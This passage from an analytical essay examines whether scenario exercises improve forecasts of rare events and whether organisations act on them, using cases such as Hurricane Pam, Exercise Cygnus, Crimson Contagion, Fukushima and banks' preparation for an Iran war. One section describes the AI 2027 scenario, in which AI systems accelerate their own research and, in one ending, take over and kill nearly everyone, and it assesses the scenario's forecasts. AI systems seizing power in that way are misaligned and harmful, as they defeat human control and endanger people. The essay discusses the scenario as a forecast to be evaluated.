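| **First week** | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| **Middle two weeks** | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| **Last week** | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved scores by about 9 percent in the first week but hardly at all later, while probability training helped throughout. Imagination plausibly helps most when people have had little time to think about a question, though the differences between weeks could partly be chance. In *Better forecasting*, Collins puts the improvement at around 10 percent for both kinds of training over four years, but Mellers and colleagues had dropped the separate scenario course by the second year.

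These results seem to contradict Tetlock's earlier ones, but he was on the research team and the course took his findings into account. It warned people not to predict too much change, not to build incoherent scenarios and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. The tournament therefore tested scenarios and these warnings together, and it can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

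The tournament largely left out grey swans, but one question was about a fairly unlikely event: whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams with training scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people who had worked alone. One question proves nothing about training, but this one shows how good habits, such as keeping estimates near an event's usual frequency, can look bad when something unusual happens.

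### What could reconcile the results

Whether a scenario improves people's judgement may depend largely on how badly they neglected the event beforehand. Suppose that a scenario multiplies people's estimates by 3.4, as the invasion of Poland did in Istanbul, and that the true chance of an event is 2 percent. A planner who starts at 0.5 percent ends at 1.7 percent, which is nearly right, but one who starts at 2 percent ends at 6.8 percent, which is much too high. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance is above 1 percent, the scenario corrects the first planner's decision and doesn't change the second's. If the safeguard is worth buying only above 5 percent, the scenario leads the second planner to waste money on it.

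This would explain why scenarios did so much harm among specialists on Canada, who had little neglect to correct. It would also mean that scenarios are safest for events participants have never considered and most misleading for those already in the news, which people tend to choose. But no experiment has deliberately varied how neglected an event is at the start, so this remains a guess.

The number of scenarios doesn't have a simple effect on judgement. In the freight workshops, judgements moved towards a single scenario, and average confidence didn't change after the experts had seen them all. But Tetlock's experts considered many scenarios and exaggerated the probability of most of them, while the business students used only one of the two they received. Several scenarios probably help only if people consider each one fairly and divide a fixed total probability among them.

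Keeping the total at 100 percent helps limit this inflation, but it matters when people apply the rule. Tetlock's experts corrected their totals after inflating them, while the tournament's forecasters learned the rule before they began. Planners could go further and write down a probability for each broad outcome before the exercise, then divide it among the paths leading to that outcome. If they gave a break-up of Canada 10 percent, four paths to it would have to share that 10 percent. They could still raise the broad figure, but only after naming something they had learned and spending as much time on why the event might not happen as on why it might. This would help them tell whether a scenario had reminded them of something relevant or was merely vivid, though they might still neglect some possibilities if they were too reluctant to change their first figure.

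The experiments also measured different things, including people's confidence in a forecast, the width of the ranges they gave, the probability they assigned to an event and the quality of their decisions. These can change in different directions. An exercise may lead people to overestimate how likely a scenario is and still leave them with a better plan, as long as they respond by keeping their options open instead of preparing only for that scenario.

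### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether scenarios make people more accurate about rare events. Testing this would require many such events with known outcomes. Researchers could take them from old records that participants wouldn't recognise, instead of waiting decades for new ones. For example, they could show people the accounts of 1,000 banks from many different years, 20 of which failed within two years, with names and dates removed.

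One group of participants would estimate the chance of failure from the accounts alone. A second group would first work through one scenario of how a bank like this could fail, and a third would work through several scenarios, including ways for it to survive. Half of the third group would also have to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent. The researchers could then compare everyone's estimates with what happened.

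If the true rate is 2 percent, showing reliably that an estimate of 1.7 percent is better than one of 0.5 percent takes roughly 970 independent cases, so a thousand banks would be about enough. Showing that 6.8 percent is worse than 0.5 percent takes only about 290. Small experiments are therefore more likely to detect the harm from scenarios than the benefit.

The hardest part would be measuring neglect, because asking people how likely a bank is to fail draws their attention to failure. Researchers would first have to ask participants which outcomes they would prepare for if they ran the bank. They could then see whether scenarios helped those who had left failure off their lists and misled those who had included it.

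## Whether exercises foresaw events and whether anyone acted

An accurate judgement about a rare event helps only if somebody acts on it. When a disaster catches a government or company unprepared, either nobody there had thought of it, or somebody had and the organisation did too little. Scenario planners mostly work on the first problem. If the second is more common, organisations would gain more from dealing with dangers they already know about than from imagining new ones.

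### Grey rhinos

Michele Wucker makes the strongest case that the main failure is in the response. In *The Gray Rhino* (2016), she describes large, visible and probable dangers that people expect but still ignore. Grey rhinos differ mainly in probability from grey swans, which people neglect because they think them unlikely.

Kutler (2021), in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, quotes Wucker saying she has "lost count of the crises for which warnings were plentiful" but which people still called black swans. Kutler's examples include the 2008 financial crisis, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Covid-19. Michael Mainelli, who chairs a London consultancy, tells Kutler that the World Economic Forum had classified pandemics appropriately in its yearly ranking of global risks. He thinks the people who could have acted ignored the risk because many dangers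 compete for limited money and nobody had clear responsibility.

The ranking is weaker evidence than Mainelli suggests. Infectious disease had been on the Forum's lists since 2006, but it came first for impact in January 2021, after a year of Covid-19. In January 2020 it was tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. Officials who read that edition could reasonably have worried more about other risks.

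Documents written before a disaster are better evidence of whether people foresaw it than claims made afterward, when anyone can call the danger obvious. They record what people had described and what they did about it.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the state of Louisiana brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge for a week to plan for an invented hurricane called Pam. It was a slow Category 3 storm that pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and flooded parts of the city to a depth of 3 to 6 metres. The planners assumed that only about a third of residents would leave beforehand and estimated that about 60,000 people would die.

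Katrina struck 13 months later and flooded about 80 percent of the city. The exercise had described the disaster well in outline but got some important details wrong. In the scenario, water flowed over the levees, but in Katrina several floodwalls collapsed, so water kept pouring in after the storm had passed. The scenario also assumed that two thirds of residents would stay, whereas 80 to 90 percent left in time. Katrina killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people in all the states it hit, depending on how deaths are counted. The larger evacuation explains only part of the gap between this and the scenario's death toll. If only 10 to 20 percent of residents had stayed in the scenario, its toll would have fallen in proportion to between 9,000 and 18,000, still far too high.

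*Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, a US Senate committee's 2006 investigation, describes a plan that officials had started but not finished. Rescuers used some ideas from the exercise, such as taking people from flooded houses to dry collection points and treating patients at temporary medical sites. But officials were still working on transport for people without cars when the storm came. FEMA had cancelled a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it couldn't find about $15,000 for travel.

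Katrina therefore supports Wucker's view fairly well. Officials had foreseen the flood and knew that many people had no way to leave. Better foresight about the floodwalls might have led engineers to inspect them, but the buses would still have been missing.

### British pandemic planning

British officials tested their plans for an influenza pandemic in October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a three-day exercise with more than 950 participants from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons. They had to manage the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the country had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received any.

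The organisers concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of their 22 detailed lessons concerned the health service's plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care. Local officials doubted that social care could cope. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month, many without a Covid-19 test.

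The death toll was also close to the scenario's. By mid-2023, doctors had recorded Covid-19 on more than 225,000 British death certificates. But the exercise left out much of what the government had to decide in 2020. According to the UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, the designers did not intend the exercise to cover other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. Because the scenario began in the seventh week, participants did not have to decide whether to close borders, trace contacts or order people to stay at home.

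The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that even its preparations for influenza were inadequate. Yet in February 2016 some officials had run a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for plans for quarantine and self-isolation, but in 2020 the government had no such plans ready for a large outbreak.

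The government responded to Cygnus in February 2017, when ministers commissioned a programme of work on pandemic influenza. A draft law written under the programme became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. An official analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches each of the 22 lessons to work that followed, but the Inquiry heard that only eight had led to completed action by June 2020. Much of the work had stopped for about a year from late 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

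Some of the neglected preparations were cheap, such as designing medical studies in advance and keeping them on standby so that researchers can start them as soon as a new disease appears. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that between 2009 and January 2020, the government's main funder of health research committed about £3.8 million to nine such contracts, or £380,000 a year. This was less than 0.04 percent of the funder's annual spending of more than £1 billion. In the same period, the government's worst-case planning scenario for influenza included 820,000 deaths.

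### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza home from China, and officials first detected it in Chicago. The virus infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals and local authorities took part in the main exercise in August.

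The department's draft report from October 2019 described several problems that reappeared in 2020. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states received conflicting advice about closing schools, and American manufacturers couldn't produce enough masks and other protective equipment. Covid-19 eventually killed more than a million people in the United States.

Crimson Contagion missed the first major American failure of the pandemic. In February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a faulty test, and for several weeks the country could not tell how far the coronavirus had spread. The exercise began after its fictional influenza virus had spread widely. Participants also had drugs and a stock of vaccine ingredients that might work against influenza, whereas in 2020 there was no proven drug or vaccine for Covid-19.

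Crimson Contagion is weak evidence of neglect on its own, though journalists often cite it as a warning that the government ignored. The first known American case of Covid-19 came about three months after the exercise's draft report, which was too little time to build mask factories and rewrite the law. The stockpile of masks is better evidence. The government used up much of it during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in 2009 and largely failed to replace the masks over the next ten years.

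### The tsunami estimate for Fukushima

The case of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan involved a calculation rather than an exercise. In 2002, a government panel of earthquake researchers warned that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone off the country's Pacific coast. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, estimated the tsunami that such an earthquake could cause there. They took a model of an 1896 earthquake further north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and found that the tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level. Most of the reactors stood on ground 10 metres high, and the plant's official design assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres.

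In July 2008, a senior TEPCO executive decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before the company built anything. The company told its regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 metres and knocked out nearly all the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

The calculated tsunami height was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released roughly ten times as much energy as the calculation assumed. The tsunami came over the eastern side of the plant, while the calculation had put the highest water in the south. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, because a sea wall based on the estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. An investigation for the Japanese parliament had concluded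 in 2012 that the disaster was man-made.

The court's point is a good objection to a sea wall but a weak one to precautions such as watertight doors and generators on higher ground, which would have helped whichever direction the water came from.

TEPCO also had reason to act before experts settled the dispute about the estimate. The government panel put the chance of a great earthquake in any particular part of the trench at about 6 percent over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. Even if TEPCO's engineers had given this warning only one chance in ten of being right, the annual chance would still have been about 1 in 5,000. International guidance for older nuclear plants sets a target of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to the reactor core from all causes. The comparison is rough, because not every such earthquake would have sent a 15-metre wave to Fukushima, but it suggests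 that the company could not safely wait for certainty.

### Banks and the war with Iran

In December 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the 110 banks it directly supervises to work out which geopolitical events could seriously harm them. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Normal shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's traded oil, soon stopped.

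ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the results of a test in which each bank had to invent a scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. About a quarter of the banks explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East that closed the strait. Banks also often mentioned the war in Ukraine, trade between China and the United States, and Taiwan. According to the Risk.net article *Crisis? Which crisis?*, some concentrated on tariffs.

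The one-quarter figure is not a simple success rate, because each bank could name up to five events, which made it easier to include the right one. Banks also had to choose the events that would hurt them most, not the most likely ones, so a bank with few customers exposed to oil prices might sensibly have left Iran out. The figure would be better evidence of foresight if it counted only the scenarios that banks finished before the war.

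The ECB found a more serious weakness in how banks planned to respond. Many intended to take similar steps in a crisis, and these steps could become less effective if all the banks took them together. For example, a bank's plan to raise money by selling bonds may look sound on its own but fail if twenty others are selling the same bonds, because the sales will push down the price.

Analysts at the bank HSBC identified the right danger but did not change their main forecast. When the war began, they called transit through Hormuz their main concern for the oil market and warned that a closure would cut the world off from the Gulf's spare production capacity. But they kept their 2026 forecast for Brent crude, the international benchmark, at $65 a barrel, according to Asianet Newsable's *HSBC keeps Brent at $65 for 2026 despite risks from Iran strikes*. By May the price was above $100, according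 to CeFPro Connect's *Banks Rework Risk Frameworks as Iran Crisis Deepens* (2026).

HSBC's stress scenarios covered a much worse outcome. In one, disclosed with its results for the first quarter of 2026, oil rose to $145 and share prices fell by 35 percent. The Asian Banker's *HSBC's best returns in 20 years meet a $1.3 billion credit charge* reports that the bank expected this to cut its pre-tax profit by about $2 to $3 billion if it took no countermeasures. HSBC described the effect as a "mid-to-high single digit percentage". It also set aside an extra $300 million because of the conflict, according to China Daily (2026).

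These figures suggest that HSBC could have absorbed a much larger shock than it had seen by May. They are weak evidence that its scenarios foresaw the war, because the bank disclosed them two months after the fighting began. The figures also depend on the bank's own model of how a war affects its borrowers.

Paterakis (2026), in *Banks try to prepare for – not predict – geopolitical shocks*, reported that the attacks on Iran had also tested the framework of KeyBank, a regional American bank. A bank that aims only to be prepared has to be judged by what it did differently, because missing a prediction doesn't count as a failure. For both banks, that would mean comparing the limits, reserves and hedges they had before 28 February with those they would have had without the scenarios.

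Operational risk managers at other financial firms had played down the prospect of a major conflict, according to Risk.net's *Top 10 op risks*. But WestExec Advisors, a consultancy, told clients on the Friday evening before the attack that there was a 65 percent chance of military action that weekend, the Oman Observer reported. Some firms were already preparing, but a few hours' notice is too short to rebuild a loan portfolio, though it is enough to call staff or buy some protection.

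The events of June 2025 may explain some of the complacency. Israel struck Iran's nuclear programme that month, but markets moved surprisingly little, as Energy Risk's *Why Iran tensions failed to rattle markets* describes. A manager who had prepared for an oil shock that summer would have seen little benefit, and might have found it harder to get money to prepare again the following winter.

### AI 2027

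Most scenarios have no dates, which makes it hard to tell whether they are coming true. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an exception. Written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and describes, often month by month, how artificial intelligence might develop. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up their own research, and by March 2027 they have a system that outperforms the best human programmers. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone, and another in which people slow down and keep control.

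In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the claims about 2025. They found that measurable quantities, such as scores on tests of AI systems, had progressed about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Most of the claims they couldn't quantify were on schedule.

A little arithmetic shows what this implies for the dates. The scenario allows 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take

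23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

and arrive around March 2028. This assumes a constant pace, although the scenario's central claim is that progress will speed up as AI does more of the research. The grade for 2025 covers the period before most of that acceleration, so it says little about whether the acceleration will happen. It is even weaker evidence about the endings.

The authors also graded their own work, which could have made them generous, and they had to decide how much each claim counted. But they published the claims before grading them and included those that turned out wrong, so readers can check the grades.

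US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. This is evidence that a scenario can bring a neglected possibility to an official's attention, but it doesn't show that he acted on it.

### What a list of hits leaves out

Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are famous because similar disasters followed. A list of famous exercises therefore leaves out those whose scenarios didn't happen, just as a collection of ignored warnings leaves out the ones that proved wrong.

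A small sample in Kutler's June 2021 article doesn't have this problem, because it lists "grey swans" that two groups of investment analysts had named for that year. Macro Hive listed a surge in inflation, negative yields on US government debt, carbon taxes around the world, military escalation between China and the United States over Taiwan, and the discovery of intelligent aliens. Emiel van den Heiligenberg of Legal & General named the Hong Kong dollar breaking its link to the US dollar, a central bank's digital currency going mainstream and sinking bitcoin, Covid-19 research producing treatments for other illnesses, and 2021 being the warmest year on record.

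Only one of the nine clearly happened. American inflation reached 7 percent in December 2021, its highest level in almost 40 years. The claim about new treatments was too vague to score. There was tension over Taiwan but no fighting. Van den Heiligenberg had joked that a record-warm year was too likely to count as a grey swan, but 2021 was cooler than several of the years before it. Quoting only the inflation entry would make these lists look very successful.

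Government scenarios have a similar record. In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 National Planning Scenarios to prepare for emergencies. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion, the release of nerve gas and a bombing campaign. The others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a major hurricane. Four have arguably happened in the United States since then: Hurricane Katrina, the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and one of several large cyberattacks. A stricter count would include only Katrina, because the pandemic and the bombing were much milder than the scenarios and the planners had imagined a different cyberattack.

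Even a few successes are weak evidence of foresight, because a long list of unlikely scenarios will probably include at least one that comes true. If 15 independent scenarios each had a 10 percent chance of coming true within 20 years, the chance of at least one hit would be 79 percent, and the expected number of hits would be 1.5. A planner who picked the 15 at random from a much longer list of equally likely dangers would do just as well on average.

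Studies that count both hits and misses are rare, and the best-known ones cover technology forecasts rather than exercises. In 1967, Herman Kahn, who brought scenarios from RAND to business, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 with a panel of judges, who rated about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but less than half of those in every other field. The results are a reason to be wary of confident experts, but they can't show how often rare disasters follow a scenario. There appears to be no comparable count for emergency exercises.

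Exercises can be worth the money even if few of their scenarios come true. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent pays for itself if one scenario in twenty comes true. The hospital group could use a break-even probability for the same reason. But without knowing how many scenarios didn't come true, a government can't tell whether its exercises are right often enough to justify such precautions, and historians can't judge how unreasonable an official was to ignore an exercise.

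### What stops people from acting

Precautions cost money now, while their benefits come later or not at all. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) studied how American counties voted in presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, and found that voters rewarded the governing party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who wants to win the next election therefore has little reason to spend on prevention, even when it would save far more than it costs.

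When a precaution succeeds, it can also look unnecessary. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on the 2009 influenza pandemic, which killed 457 people there, and critics accused the government of overreacting. The virus turned out to be mild, so most of the money probably did not save lives, but officials could not have known that when they ordered the vaccine. If voters judge such decisions by what happened rather than by what officials knew at the time, officials will learn to delay precautions.

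Another obstacle is that often no one is responsible for acting on a finding. The preface to Public Health England's report on Cygnus suggests that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether to do more. The report often says that "consideration should be given" to a measure. Such wording names no person, deadline or budget, so every organisation can agree with a lesson and leave another to act on it. Disagreement about who should lead, as in Crimson Contagion, makes this more likely.

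People also can't act on findings they haven't seen. Peters reports in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that the Covid-19 Inquiry heard central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus from local authorities. Several of those lessons concerned social care and the handling of the dead, in which local authorities play a large part. The report might have helped with the Covid-19 pandemic, but the government didn't publish it until the pandemic was well under way, four years after the exercise.

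Finally, a request for more research can delay a decision indefinitely without anyone refusing to act. TEPCO's executives could truthfully say they were studying the tsunami estimate. A deadline might have helped, as might a cheap interim precaution that did not depend on the study's result.

These obstacles support Wucker's view, but they also show that imagination and response can't be fully separated. An official with 15 scenarios and money to prepare for three has to judge which are most likely or most damaging, and the scenarios usually don't include that information. Some apparent refusals to act are therefore reasonable choices that turned out badly.

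### Remedies and their results

The clearest success was at another Japanese nuclear plant, Tokai No. 2, about 110 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. In 2007, the local prefecture published a new estimate of the tsunami risk. The plant's operator responded by replacing a 4.9-metre wall around its seawater pumps with one 6.1 metres high. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, so water disabled one pump and the backup generator that depended on it. The other two generators kept running, and the reactor shut down safely.

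The operator acted on a tsunami estimate only slightly higher than its existing wall, so its precaution cost much less than the one TEPCO faced. The case still shows that an imperfect response can be enough. It is far less famous than Fukushima, presumably because the disaster was prevented.

On 17 December 2019, South Korea's disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with pneumonia caused by an unknown coronavirus. The specialists worked out how to identify and test for such a virus, and they used that work when the first real case arrived in January. Nobody had to pass the findings on, because the people at the exercise were the ones who would have to do the testing. By early February, the country had approved a commercial test. The exercise was probably less important to that approval than a legal change made after the 2015 MERS outbreak, which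 let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended several ways to make governments respond to exercises. It called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness, according to a summary by REHIS, a Scottish environmental health institute. Governments would have to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, and keep these documents in one online archive, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry also recommended red teams, groups of outsiders who challenge official advice and plans.

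Publication dates would make inaction easier to see, but a ministry could still publish an action plan on time and then fail to fund it or carry it out. In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) listed the recommendation for regular preparedness reports as closed, but not the recommendations on exercises and on publishing their lessons. That autumn it ran Pegasus, a national exercise about a new enterovirus. The best test of the reforms will be how many of Pegasus's lessons officials have carried out by the next exercise, since they can count these without waiting for another pandemic.

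Energy Risk's *Break down silos to manage geopolitics* reports that some risk managers value scenario exercises for bringing together teams that rarely talk, such as a bank's treasury and operations staff. They argue that these contacts help even when events unfold differently from the scenario. This is plausible and would explain how an exercise about the wrong virus could still be useful. But the claim is also convenient, because no outcome could count against it. An organisation could test it by running an unannounced drill and comparing how quickly teams that had taken part in an exercise and teams that had not reached the right people.
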